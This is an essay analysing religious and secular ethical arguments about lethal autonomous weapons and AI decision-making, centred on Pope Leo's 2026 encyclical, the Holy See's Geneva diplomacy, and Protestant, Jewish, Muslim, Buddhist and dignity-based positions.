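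In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note that Francis had commissioned. Its 117 paragraphs compare human and artificial intelligence and include a warning against lethal autonomous weapons. According to Spadaro, its central claim is that intelligence in the fullest sense includes an openness to truth that is moral and spiritual, with conscience, responsibility and a soul. This starting point is more openly religious than that of paragraph 198.

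The main change in May 2026 was in the authority behind the position. An encyclical is one of the highest forms of Catholic teaching, as the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026) explains, and no earlier encyclical had included the appeal against autonomous weapons. Catholics owe an encyclical more deference than they owe a diplomat's speech, though it gives non-Catholics no extra reason to agree.

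### What Leo allows and what he requires

Leo does not want armies to give up AI. In paragraph 183 he accepts that it can help protect civilians, and in paragraph 198 he says that building sound values into machines still matters. The second concession can look strange, since a machine's values might seem irrelevant if it is never allowed to make the decision.

One answer is that a machine can shape a decision without making it. A program that recommends targets reflects someone's view of how many civilian deaths are acceptable, and an officer who relies on the program adopts that view, perhaps without noticing. Leo holds that technology is "never neutral", because it takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. Good values in the software would improve the officer's decision, but he would still be obliged to make it himself.

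In paragraph 199 Leo gives three criteria for AI in war. The first is responsibility, which he wants people to define clearly at every stage, from those who design a system to those who rely on it for a particular decision. The second is enough time to judge. The third is the protection of civilians, which includes not confusing them with combatants. Leo would hardly need the second criterion if he were concerned only with weapons that fire by themselves, since they leave nobody a judgement to make. It applies much better to an officer who approves each recommended name after looking at it for a few seconds.

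The three requirements in paragraph 200 are more political. There must be a chain of responsibility leading to a human being. People must keep the decision to use lethal force under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". Countries must work together on a framework that slows the arms race and protects civilians and the infrastructure they depend on.

Paragraph 198 comes in a discussion of war, but the words "otherwise irreversible" also cover decisions such as deporting someone to a country where he may be killed or sending someone to prison for a year. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Leo said on 30 October 2026 that decisions affecting "human life, freedom, and the use of force" must remain subject to human oversight. This is a weaker demand than paragraph 198's, because a court could claim to have oversight if a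 judge looked at a few of the software's sentences each month, even though it had plainly entrusted the sentencing to the software.

### Whether the rule forbids every autonomous weapon

In paragraph 200, Leo writes that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". If either property is enough, the rule covers any automated process, including a simple sentry gun whose workings its users fully understand. If Leo meant processes that are both opaque and automated, the rule might not cover that gun.

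The grammar favours the stricter reading, and so does paragraph 198, where Leo's reasons have nothing to do with transparency. The US bishops evidently read him strictly too, since they leave out "opaque" when they paraphrase the requirement. But the word does extend the rule to software that only recommends targets, if nobody can tell why it recommended them. An officer who approves a strike on that basis gives the order himself but has no reasons of his own to weigh.

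Even on the strict reading, the rule concerns decisions to use lethal force, and not every autonomous weapon makes those. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea destroys objects with nobody inside them. The Holy See's November paper seems to allow such a gun. According to RIIAL, it calls for a clear ban on systems that select human beings as targets and on systems that can be expected to cause accidental casualties. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) also reports a call to ban weapons that choose people as targets. The paper also asks for a legally binding framework to regulate autonomous weapons, which suggests that it would not ban all of them, a position close to the two-tier approach.

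A weapon that hunts tanks is harder to classify. Its software looks for a vehicle, so in one sense it doesn't select people, but a tank usually holds three or four soldiers and the weapon will probably kill them. Killing the crew is a normal part of destroying a tank, so their deaths would not be accidental. Read literally, the November prohibition might not cover this weapon, but paragraph 198 does, because the decision is lethal whatever the software was looking for. In his October speech, Leo encouraged governments to move towards "banning lethal autonomous weapons", with no exception for those aimed at vehicles. The principle in the encyclical therefore appears to forbid more than the Holy See's diplomats have explicitly asked for.

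### The Holy See's case in Geneva

The Holy See had supported a ban at the UN as early as 2018, through Balestrero's predecessor. In August 2024 Balestrero asked for a binding treaty and for an immediate moratorium while countries prepared it. Monsignor Daniel Pacho repeated the call for a moratorium at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026, as Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons-development* (2026) reports. The call also appears in the November paper.

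The Holy See wants a moratorium to last until there is a treaty, rather than until the weapons are proven safe. Its request is therefore consistent with an objection that testing could not remove.

Much of the November paper disputes the view that existing law is enough. RIIAL reports that the Holy See considers compliance with humanitarian law indispensable but insufficient, because one must first ask whether anyone may delegate lethal force at all. It adds that applying the law takes interpretation, good faith and prudent judgement, for instance about proportionality, and describes these as virtues that only human beings have.

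The paper also invokes the Martens clause, a long-standing provision in treaties on war under which people keep the protection of "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule covers them. Public conscience differs from the conscience in paragraph 99 because it depends at least partly on current opinion, and people could come to accept autonomous weapons, as they came to accept submarines. A ban based on the Martens clause alone would be less secure than one based on Leo's argument, though lawyers would find it easier to use.

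Other objections in the paper depend on how the systems are built and used. It warns about biased data, programming errors, cyberattacks and opposing algorithms whose reactions to each other rapidly escalate a conflict. It also says that supervision in name only is not real control, and that officials need a genuine opportunity to question a recommendation and refuse to use force.

Pacho and Leo both argue that autonomous weapons make it easier to start a war. The US bishops call reducing the danger to soldiers a laudable goal, but fear that a government which risks no soldiers of its own will go to war more readily. That sounds plausible, but their briefing offers no evidence for it. The argument also applies to remotely piloted drones and long-range missiles, which protect the soldiers who use them just as well. It is therefore a reason to worry about fighting from a distance in general,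 whether or not a machine picks the target.

### Is just war theory outdated?

Just war theory sets moral conditions for going to war and for conduct within it. Stimson (2026), in *Pope Leo, AI, and Just War Theory*, summarises its history. Augustine held that only a lawful authority may declare war, and only for a just cause and with a right intention. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas stated these three conditions more precisely. Later writers clarified that war must also be a last resort, have a reasonable chance of success, and do no more harm than it prevents.

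In paragraph 192, Leo calls just war theory "outdated". He says that people have "all too often" used it to justify any kind of war, and that humanity now has better tools, such as dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness. He still accepts a right to self-defence "in the strictest sense".

Stimson, a lawyer at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, replies that "the abuse of a doctrine does not refute it". He argues that nobody abolishes money because some of it is counterfeit. In *Pope Leo Is Wrong About Just War*, Maginnis (2026), a retired US Army lieutenant colonel at the Family Research Council, a Christian advocacy group, makes the same point about contracts, which people sometimes break. He adds that dialogue and diplomacy are not an alternative to just war theory, because its condition of last resort already requires them.

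Both points are logically sound, but Leo might still answer that a public doctrine is partly a tool, and that people can reasonably abandon a tool that is misused more often than not. Maginnis tries to answer this with a recent case. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Christians asked whether diplomacy had really run out, whether a president could act without new authorisation from Congress, and whether the civilian deaths were proportionate. He thinks this public argument proves that the doctrine is working. His example is good evidence that the theory helps people criticise a war, but since the attack happened anyway, it is no evidence that the theory helps prevent one.

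The critics' main argument about AI is that each danger Leo describes is a reason to apply just war theory more strictly. Maginnis argues that because AI speeds up decisions and makes it easier to start fighting, governments should be more careful that war is a last resort. Autonomous systems blur who is accountable, so he thinks it is more important to insist on a legitimate authority. He adds that if machines raise the risk of escalation, commanders must pay closer attention to proportionality, and if targeting software confuses civilians with soldiers, the duty to tell them apart becomes more urgent.

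Maginnis's argument is persuasive, but it is aimed at a claim Leo doesn't quite make, that the dangers of AI discredit the just war tradition. Leo's reasons in paragraph 192 are abuse and the existence of better alternatives, and he doesn't discuss AI weapons until several paragraphs later. There he relies on part of the tradition himself, repeating the duty of distinction, a standard principle of just conduct in war. It is hard to believe that he thinks this principle outdated. Paragraph 192 makes much more sense as a rejection of the part of the theory that permits governments to go to war.

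There is little disagreement about the weapons themselves. Stimson says that algorithms have no conscience, do not understand mercy and bear no guilt, and that machines may assist human judgement but must not replace it. He wants humans to decide whether to use force, approve lethal targeting and be able to call off an attack. He thinks the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already reflects this principle, but the directive permits some weapons to attack without anyone approving the particular target. His own standard would forbid those weapons if they kill people. A Catholic could reject everything Leo says about just war and still accept his rule on machines, as Stimson and Maginnis more or less do.

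### The defenders' reading

The National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* presents paragraph 192 as the predictable next step in a long development. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's bishops, accepted a right of legitimate defence, but only while no international authority was strong enough to keep the peace. The Catechism of 1992 set strict conditions, including that the aggressor's damage be "lasting, grave, and certain", and said that the power of modern weapons weighs heavily in judging them. John Paul II opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Leo has said that the whole concept of war has needed re-evaluating since the nuclear age began.

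The defenders' best evidence, which the Register omits, is Francis's statement in his 2020 encyclical *Fratelli Tutti* that it is very difficult nowadays to invoke the old criteria for a just war. That statement explains why Leo says he is "reaffirming" something. The older examples are weaker evidence. The Council and the Catechism made the conditions for a just war harder to meet, and someone can oppose a particular war because it fails them. Those texts fit Maginnis's view, that the Church should apply the theory more strictly, at least as well as they fit Leo's.

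The disagreement is partly about terminology, because strict self-defence needs conditions too. Somebody has to judge whether an attack is under way and how much force would stop it, and the Catechism's conditions for legitimate defence cover these questions. Ukraine's supporters can distinguish its defence from Russia's invasion without just war theory, because Ukraine is defending itself, although Maginnis says they could not. But part of the disagreement is substantive, since Stimson thinks that force may also be necessary to punish grave wrongs, which strict self-defence does not allow. It is less clear what Leo would say about the countries that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, because they were defending another country. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads a Vatican department, said that the encyclical reaffirms self-defence and yet leaves it "impossible to justify a war". That would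 seem to rule out the Kuwait campaign, unless he is using "war" in a narrow sense.

Self-defence also produces the hardest case for Leo's rule on machines. Suppose a small country is resisting an invasion and the invader jams the radio link between its pilots and their drones. If a pilot has already locked on to a particular tank, the drone can finish the attack without the link, and a person has still chosen the target. A drone that searched for its own targets would be more useful, and a Ukrainian minister has called autonomous drones fundamental to his country's victory, The Catholic Herald reports. Leo's rule would forbid the searching drone even to a country whose cause he accepts, because a right to fight does not make every means of fighting permissible. The Council said much the same in 1965. If the invader ignores the rule, a defender that obeys it fights at a disadvantage. A treaty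 that bound both sides would be fairer, but the November conference agreed only to two years of work on an instrument that may or may not be binding, according to Anews.

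## Protestant, Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist arguments

No one has the authority over Protestants, Jews, Muslims or Buddhists that the Pope has over Catholics. A council of churches or a rabbinical committee that condemns killing by machine speaks for itself and perhaps for its members, and many people in the same religion will disagree with it. Like *Magnifica Humanitas*, most of the religious texts on the subject claim that a human being must answer for a killing, but they base very different restrictions on that claim.

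### Protestants for and against a ban

The World Council of Churches (WCC), a fellowship of Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches, has wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons since 2013. Its assembly in Busan, South Korea, that year recommended a "pre-emptive" ban, meaning that states should act before anyone deployed such weapons, according to the WCC's *Action now to stop killer robots in future*. The council was still using the word in June 2026, Independent Catholic News reports, although three years earlier it had endorsed an interfaith text that described weapons of growing autonomy as already in use.

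The council's general secretary, Jerry Pillay, gave its reasons in the *WCC general secretary address at the Religions for Peace 2026 International Council* (2026). His argument rests on the dignity that God gives to every person. He says that delegating a decision that could kill or injure someone to a machine undermines that dignity, and that no machine will ever have the moral reasoning, empathy and grasp of context needed to respect it. The second claim supports a permanent ban, rather than a moratorium, only if machines will never gain these abilities. Pillay doesn't defend that prediction, and it raises the same unsettled question about the mind as the argument from rules.

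Pillay defines human control as requiring that people can interrupt a system at any stage, that its operators understand what it can and cannot do, and that someone is accountable for any harm. This definition would permit some weapons that his argument for human control rules out. A sentry gun with an attentive, well-trained operator and an off switch could meet all three conditions while still choosing whom to shoot, which he objects to on grounds of dignity.

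The main religious case for restricting such weapons without banning them comes from American evangelicals. The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, set it out in its statement of principles, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Christianity Today (2019) reports that about 65 evangelical leaders initially endorsed the statement, including pastors, professors and the convention's president.

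Like Pillay, the signatories believe that God made human beings in his image. But in their article on war, they accept that AI may reduce loss of life and protect civilians better. They require human oversight or review of any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables, and they hold people fully responsible for whatever the system does. They seem to reason that AI is a tool and that God will judge people for how they use it, so people remain responsible however much the tool does. Love of neighbour then gives people a reason to use a tool that spares their neighbours' lives.

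A supporter of the WCC could object that people are sometimes responsible for decisions they didn't make, as a parent is for a window that a child breaks. So if the person targeted had a claim to a human decision, blaming a commander afterwards doesn't satisfy it. An evangelical could answer that civilians also have a claim to protection, and that some of them might die because of a ban.

The phrase "oversight or review" is also very broad. It covers a human in the loop or on the loop, and it might even cover a panel that reviews the video the next day, in which case it would restrict very little.

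The World Council of Churches reports that at an interfaith meeting it hosted in Geneva in August 2024, the Nigerian Methodist minister Kolade Fadahunsi asked who carries the sin if a machine kills without any human control. He meant the question as an objection to such weapons, but Jewish law has an answer to it.

### Jewish law on agents and golems

In Jewish law, or halakhah, a person can appoint an agent, and what the agent does, such as buying a field, counts as the sender's own act. The Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, makes an exception for wrongdoing. If one man sends another to steal, the thief is responsible, because he should have obeyed God rather than the man who sent him. The exception applies only to an agent who has duties of his own and could have refused. A courtyard, which in Jewish law can acquire things for its owner, has no duties and cannot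 refuse, so if a goat is stolen by means of a courtyard, the courtyard's owner is to blame.

Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, puts machines in the same class as the courtyard. The law committee of Conservative Judaism approved his responsum, a rabbi's written answer to a legal question, by 18 votes to none. In a passage reprinted in Scribe Quarterly's *On One Foot* (2025), he says whipping an autonomous vehicle would be as absurd as punishing the courtyard.

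A 2026 essay in Public Discourse reaches a similar result from the legend of the golem, a man-made creature that obeys commands. In the Talmud, Rabbi Zeira speaks to a golem that a colleague has made, gets no reply and returns it to dust. Centuries later, Tzvi Ashkenazi, a chief rabbi of Amsterdam, ruled that a golem could not be one of the ten men needed for communal prayer. The essay infers that a golem cannot have obligations, so whoever sends it out must answer for everything it does. It concludes that Jewish law forbids no technology outright and that a commander may use an autonomous weapon if he accepts full responsibility for it.

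The essay also challenges Leo to explain why AI may aim radiation at a tumour but not a missile at a terrorist cell, when both actions are irreversible. The medical case is easier to explain because a doctor has identified the tumour and the patient has agreed to its destruction. The machine therefore resembles a drone finishing an attack on a tank that a pilot has chosen.

The main weakness of the permissive conclusion is that a rule about who answers for a wrong doesn't settle who may risk committing it. The golem essay relies partly on the law of damages, under which a man whose fire spreads to his neighbour's field must pay for the damage. Money can't compensate for a death as it can for a burnt field.

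Nevins accepts that the sender is responsible but still restricts what the sender may do. His ruling, as quoted by Berman (2020) in *Jewish Law, Techno-Ethics, and Autonomous Weapon Systems*, requires human approval for any force that will be lethal to human beings. An army might therefore have to keep operators on duty day and night to authorise lethal defensive attacks. Nevins also takes the case for machines seriously, noting that driver error causes about 90% of road deaths in the United States and that soldiers get tired and frightened. He considers an argument he credits to Yoni Brafman, that using machines would be "arguably mandatory" if they became more morally consistent than people.

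The ruling refers to the exceptionally strict evidence that Jewish law requires before anyone may kill. This objection might not last, since a machine with better sensors could one day meet a higher standard of evidence than a person could. In a later summary, however, Nevins adds that people must maintain the boundary between human and artificial life, an objection that better sensors wouldn't resolve.

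Berman himself argues that a soldier must be able to refuse an immoral order to count as a moral agent. In the First Book of Samuel, for example, King Saul's guards refuse his order to kill the priests of Nob. Berman doubts that anyone could program this ability into a weapon built to obey. An engineer could make a weapon that rejected any target marked as a hospital, but it would then be obeying an earlier order based on the engineer's moral judgment.

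A sceptic can cite the same story as evidence that human refusal is a real but unreliable check on rulers, because Saul found another man, Doeg, who was willing to do the killing.

Berman also argues that because Jewish law requires a human to slaughter animals, it can hardly be less careful about taking human life. This inference is questionable, since the rules on slaughter mainly determine which meat Jews may eat. Berman says that he is contributing to a debate rather than issuing a ruling. He does not criticise fixed defensive systems, which he considers permissible and even obligatory in self-defence. He also notes that the Israeli rabbi Michael Avraham endorses autonomous weapons.

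Other Jewish writers disagree about how much dignity should count. *Jewish Ethics in the Age of Autonomous Warfare* (Sapir, 2023) describes a hypothetical drone that estimates a strike's chance of success, the harm to bystanders and the public outrage, then decides whether to shoot. The essay calls the broad use of such weapons "a terrible moral mistake" because the machine's decision would involve no ethical reckoning.

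In his interview in AI and Faith's *Autonomous Weapons and Battlefield Dignity*, Mois Navon, a rabbi and computer engineer, asked whether weapons that run supposedly moral algorithms are compatible with human dignity. He returned to the problem in *Autonomous Weapons Systems for Policing* (2025), where he grants that a machine cannot recognise a person's worth, so letting it kill treats people as objects. But he ranks social harmony and the preservation of life above dignity. On that ranking, police could use such a weapon if it saved enough lives. The dignity objection would still be valid, but it would justify strict conditions on the weapon's use, not a total ban.

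### Intention and the judge in Islam

Al-Bukhari's collection opens with a famous saying of the Prophet Muhammad that actions depend on intentions. A machine has no intentions that God could judge, so the morality of its attack depends on the intentions of the people who built and sent it, and they will have to answer to God for it. At the Geneva meeting, Raza Shah Khan, who heads a Pakistani peace organisation, said that autonomous weapons cannot understand the value of life and urged states to work towards a binding treaty.

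The emphasis on intention doesn't obviously lead to a ban. Muhammad al-Shaybani, an eighth-century jurist, allowed besiegers to use mangonels, engines that hurled stones, against a city with women and children inside. If the defenders sheltered behind Muslim children, he told the besiegers to aim at the defenders. A mangonel cannot single out a soldier, so whom its crew meant to hit mattered a great deal. A modern commander might similarly say that she meant her autonomous weapon to kill only fighters. But the crew chose where to aim each stone, whereas she, like the commander at the checkpoint, formed her intention before her weapon found a target.

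In another well-known report, Usama ibn Zayd killed an enemy in battle after the man had professed Islam. Usama thought the man had said the words only to save his life. The Prophet asked whether Usama had cut open the man's heart to find out. Jurists have often concluded from this that people must judge by outward signs and leave hearts to God. A machine could follow this rule, perhaps more reliably than Usama did, but it could not take the rebuke as he did. The Prophet repeated the question until Usama wished he had become a Muslim only that day.

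The requirements for a judge, or qadi, are more restrictive. In *The Ordinances of Government*, the eleventh-century jurist al-Mawardi says that a qadi must be an adult man of sound mind, free, Muslim, upright in character, able to see and hear, and learned in the law. A program might one day count as learned, but it could hardly count as upright, because uprightness concerns how a person lives and whether he keeps his religious duties.

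Several Muslim countries now appoint women as judges, so anyone who relies on this list today must explain why some of its conditions still bind and others don't. One plausible explanation is that uprightness is part of judging well and being male is not. But a defender of AI judges can then ask whether uprightness matters for its own sake or only because corrupt judges make bad decisions.

According to another saying of the Prophet, a judge who strives to reach the right ruling and gets it wrong still earns a reward from God. The striving therefore has value of its own, and a program that was right more often than the qadi would still not qualify to be a qadi. The Prophet also told judges not to decide a case while angry, which is a reason to welcome help from software, since it never gets angry. The argument would thus forbid a machine qadi but let qadis consult software, much as they have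 long consulted scholars, provided that they still reached the judgment themselves.

### Karma and remorse in Buddhism

Intention is just as important in Buddhist ethics. In an early discourse, the Buddha identifies intention with karma, the moral force of an act that shapes what later happens to the person who did it. The *Atthasalini*, a commentary traditionally ascribed to the fifth-century monk Buddhaghosa, sets five conditions for an act of killing: there must be a living being, the killer must know that it is alive, intend to kill it, and make an effort to do so, and it must die as a result.

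A machine that neither knows nor intends anything cannot meet these conditions, but the person who sent it probably does. The commentary counts giving an order and setting a trap among the ways of killing, so a commander cannot avoid the bad karma by letting a machine fire. This gives a Buddhist a reason not to kill with any weapon, but it doesn't explain why an autonomous weapon should be worse than a rifle.

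Soka Gakkai International (SGI) is a lay Buddhist movement that began in Japan. Its statement of 23 July, *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), bases its argument on the dignity of life. Anna Ikeda, SGI's disarmament representative at the UN, told Letman (2026) that every person possesses "Buddhahood", an enlightened nature that makes them worthy of respect. The statement also makes an argument about what happens to people who fight through machines.

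It quotes the movement's late president, Daisaku Ikeda, who warned in 2014 that robotic weapons kill "with no possibility of pangs of conscience or remorse". In 2019 he recalled the former German president Richard von Weizsäcker, who had realised as a soldier in the Second World War that the men opposite were probably worried about their own survival too. Ikeda asked whether anyone would still hold back, even for a moment, because of such a thought, or afterwards feel the remorse that makes people want to rebuild peace.

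In SGI's view, remorse is fitting and also useful, because it helps to end wars. SGI supports this last claim, which is factual, with recollection and a parable rather than evidence about how wars end. Soldiers who never see the people they kill plausibly feel less remorse, but this objection, like the one about starting wars too easily, applies equally to long-range missiles.

When governments say that more precise weapons would spare civilians, SGI asks whether such weapons would be acceptable if another state used them against one's own people. This is a fair test of sincerity, but it might not produce the answer SGI expects. If the enemy was going to attack anyway, a family living near the front might well prefer it to have the more accurate weapon.

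SGI supports a narrower restriction than the WCC originally demanded. It wants states to prohibit all systems designed to select and attack human beings and to regulate other autonomous weapons.

### What the joint statements ask for

After the Busan assembly, the World Council of Churches (WCC) and Pax Christi International, a Catholic peace movement, sponsored an interfaith declaration calling for "a comprehensive, pre-emptive ban" on fully autonomous weapons, according to the WCC's *Religious leaders urge a ban on fully autonomous weapons*. In February 2021, the WCC, Soka Gakkai International (SGI) and a Californian branch of Pax Christi repeated the demand and called for meaningful human control over the use of force, according to SGI's *SGI Joins Call for Ban on Killer Robots* (2021).

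In the 2023 interfaith call published by the World Council of Churches, the signatories ask states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can use with meaningful human control. They also ask states to regulate weapons with limited autonomy to ensure such control. This position is close to that of the Red Cross and much easier for a government to accept than the earlier declaration.

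Pax Christi International's *"Protect Us All" from this Threat to Humanity* (2023) describes the fifteen signatories as Christian, Buddhist and Muslim organisations. The list is less broad than this suggests, because six signatories are from New Zealand and some, such as the Hungarian branch of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, have no evident religious affiliation.

Jewish and Christian leaders signed a more general statement in Rome in October 2025. According to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*, they asked for AI that is accurate and transparent, protects privacy and security, and serves human dignity and the common good. They also wanted independent evaluation of AI systems. Their firmest prohibition was on superintelligence (AI that outperforms everyone at most mental tasks), which they said nobody should develop until people agree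 that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the public. One signatory, Kristine Torjesen of the Christian science organisation BioLogos, went further in her own article and called for an international ban on using AI to wage war autonomously, so evangelicals are evidently not united behind the ERLC's position.

In April 2026, 20 American faith leaders wrote to the armed services committees of Congress. Rocco's *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons* quotes their view that the decision to take a life "must never be delegated to a machine". They asked Congress to pass clear, enforceable standards for human oversight because they found the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" too vague. This request was milder than their principle, since such standards could still permit some autonomous weapons.

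The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation publicised the letter along with a poll in which 75% of Americans agreed that lethal decisions should involve meaningful human judgement rather than be "left entirely to AI systems". Someone who supported autonomous weapons with a human supervisor could have agreed with that, so the poll is only weak evidence of support for stricter rules.

### Whether agreement strengthens the conclusion

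Agreement between people who start from different premises can be evidence that their conclusion is right, but it is weaker evidence if they have consulted each other. The World Council of Churches and Soka Gakkai International both belong to the Stop Killer Robots campaign and have written statements together, and believers who disagreed with those statements presumably didn't sign them.

Some premises are related too. Jews and Christians take the belief that humans are made in God's image from the same chapter of Genesis. Berman cites the Mishnah, an early code of Jewish law, for the idea that killing one person is like destroying all humanity. The Qur'an makes the same comparison and presents it as something God told the Children of Israel.

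Several of the arguments also depend on the claim that machines will never have human consciousness. The 2023 call makes this claim and says that many AI scientists largely agree, but the question is unsettled. If the claim turned out to be false, Pillay's argument and the interfaith call would both lose a premise they depend on.

Having several arguments for a law is still an advantage, because the law can survive if one of them fails. A person can accept the Buddhist argument from intention without believing in a creator, and the right-reasons argument without being religious. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Autonomous Weapons and the Significance of Choosing Not to Use Force* makes a secular case very like Ikeda's, that something important is lost when no soldier can choose to hold fire. The religious writers agree that a human being must answer for a killing, but they don't agree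 on a ban, and the ERLC, the golem essay and Navon do not call for one.

### Religious reasons and public law

The philosopher John Rawls held that when citizens settle basic questions of justice, they owe one another reasons that all of them could reasonably accept. He later allowed religious arguments, provided that citizens also gave such reasons in due course. Jürgen Habermas would let anyone use religious language in public debate, but he wants religious arguments translated into generally accessible terms before a parliament or court acts on them. Nicholas Wolterstorff objects that such rules are unfair to believers, who cannot treat their faith as optional. He adds that no secular theory of justice has everyone's agreement either.

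The letter to Congress could easily pass Rawls's test. People can believe that taking a life is grave without relying on scripture, and many secular people support the request for enforceable standards. Pillay's argument is harder to translate into secular terms. A legislature could drop "God-given" and keep "dignity", much as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did in 1948. But the religious premise may also be the reason dignity outweighs the lives a machine might save, and a secular version could lose that reason.

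American constitutional law is less demanding than Rawls. In *Harris v. McRae* (1980), the Supreme Court said that a law does not establish a religion merely because it coincides with religious teaching. Congress could therefore require human approval for every lethal strike, even if most of the requirement's supporters were clergy, as long as the law also served a secular purpose such as protecting civilians.

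States can also sign a treaty for different reasons. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain liked to tell how members of a UNESCO committee said they agreed about human rights, on condition that no one asked them why. Those reasons matter when someone has to interpret the treaty. Suppose a treaty requires human control over attacks on people, and a navy installs a gun that fires at small boats rushing towards a warship, with a sailor who can stop it. The ERLC's signatories might well accept the sailor as human oversight. Nevins would require the sailor to approve any shot that would kill someone, and SGI would ask whether the designers had built the gun to attack people or boats. A court could hardly choose between these readings without asking what the rule was for.

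If autonomous weapons really would spare civilians, some people will die because of a ban, and many of them will believe neither in the image of God nor in Buddhahood. Lawmakers owe those people a reason that doesn't depend on either belief, even though a ban may seem easy to justify on religious grounds because it restrains governments and doesn't tell citizens how to worship.

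## Dignity and mercy when a machine kills or sentences

Secular supporters of a ban often appeal to human dignity, the worth everyone has simply as a person. They argue that killing people by machine wrongs them, even if they are enemy soldiers whom the law of war allows an army to kill. Like the right-reasons argument, this objection is intrinsic, but it concerns what the killer owes the victim rather than the killer's motives.

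### Data, respect and appeal

In a 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked whether it was wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill even if autonomous weapons could obey the law of war and would save lives on average. If it was, he argued, nothing else could justify using them. In his view, a human being has to make the decision and take responsibility for each death, or the weapon resembles "mechanized pesticide". When he presented the report, he said that taking any human life deserves at least some deliberation, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

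In a 2016 book chapter, Heyns wrote that people become zeros and ones in an autonomous weapon's sights. Campaigners often make this complaint by saying that a machine reduces its victim to data. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit in training who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, thinks the same attitude exists in civil life, where a database can "reduce a refugee to a datum".

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, bases his version of the dignity argument on an idea of Thomas Nagel's. Nagel held that even in war, whatever we deliberately do to another person must be aimed at him as a person, and must express an attitude to him rather than just to the situation. Nagel didn't mean this as a ban on killing. A soldier who checks whether a man is a combatant before shooting acknowledges that the man might have had a right not to be shot. If a machine does the checking, Sparrow says, it can seem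 that nobody decides whether the man lives or dies.

The dignity argument can also start from the victim's point of view. The man at the checkpoint can beg, or shout that he has children. The soldier may shoot him anyway, but can understand the plea. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* points out that people who feel mercy can choose not to kill even when killing is permissible. If the man faces a machine, he has no one to appeal to. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, the philosopher Peter Asaro holds that machines cannot at present appreciate a person's value or give reasons for what they do, so they cannot meaningfully engage with their targets.

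### Shells, landmines and real soldiers

Sparrow takes seriously the objection that an artillery shell doesn't recognise anyone either. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates probably doesn't know whom she will kill, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If the officer can still respect the people her missile kills, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon can presumably do the same.

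This leaves Sparrow with a dilemma. If the machine is something like an agent, its choice comes between the commander and the victim, and the relationship of respect is missing. If it is only a tool, the relationship is between the commander and the victim, as it is with a missile. Sparrow suspects that at least some of the weapons then in development had no agency, which would make them tools.

One response is to condemn landmines too. Heyns says that states banned them partly because machines lack "morality and mortality" and so should not have power over human life. But the preamble to the 1997 treaty banning mines emphasises the civilians, especially children, whom they kill and maim. No one has banned artillery, either. Someone could consistently hold that shelling people from ten miles away also violates their dignity, but that objection would apply to much of modern warfare, with or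 without AI.

Like Young in the debate over right reasons, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal soldier. Psychologists have found that real people perceive and reason much worse under stress, and soldiers have often made killing easier by thinking of the enemy as less than human. A defender of the dignity argument can reply that a soldier who thinks this way violates a duty he could have kept, while a machine is incapable of keeping it. This difference is real, but it doesn't help the person the soldier kills. Heller's argument also shows that a law requiring a human to pull the trigger would not by itself ensure respect for the people killed.

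The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that using the idea of dignity against autonomous weapons in particular stretches it too far. It makes little difference to people under bombardment whether the bombs come from manned or unmanned systems. One could add that most of them would presumably choose the unmanned system if it would kill fewer of them.

Sparrow discusses a real case of this kind. The historian Brian Williams argued that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes on militants to operations by the Pakistani army, which were much more destructive. People piloted those drones, but the argument would be the same for autonomous ones. Sparrow replies that such consent is coerced, because the civilians probably did nothing to cause the conflict and can choose only which danger to face.

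He is right that their preference can't justify putting them in danger in the first place. A mugger has no defence if his victim preferred losing her purse to losing her life. But if an army has good reason to fight in a valley and will do so whatever the residents want, it still has to choose its weapons. The residents' wishes are surely relevant to that choice, and it would be odd to ignore those wishes out of respect for their dignity.

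### Which version survives

Sparrow accepts that the weapon may be a tool but argues that it is a disrespectful one. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, yet almost everyone thinks it wrong because of the contempt it expresses. Convention partly determines what counts as mutilation, but the duty to respect the dead is more fundamental. Sparrow thinks that most people already see sending a robot to kill as an expression of contempt, and that this is enough to make it one.

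This also answers a common defence of autonomous weapons, that a missile does the same damage whoever or whatever fires it. If we treat the whole robot as the commander's means of killing, we must judge the robot and not just its missile. Sparrow admits that an argument from convention is weaker than critics of the weapons might like, but he believes it can still justify a treaty. The argument is also weaker if using the robot would save civilians, because protecting them seems a more important way of respecting people than avoiding what others find offensive.

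The objection that machines reduce people to data also needs revising, because soldiers see their targets as data, for instance as a pale shape in a thermal sight. When a machine kills, the wrong seems to be that no one can look past the data and ask whether this particular man has to die. That makes it the same objection as the one about having no one to appeal to.

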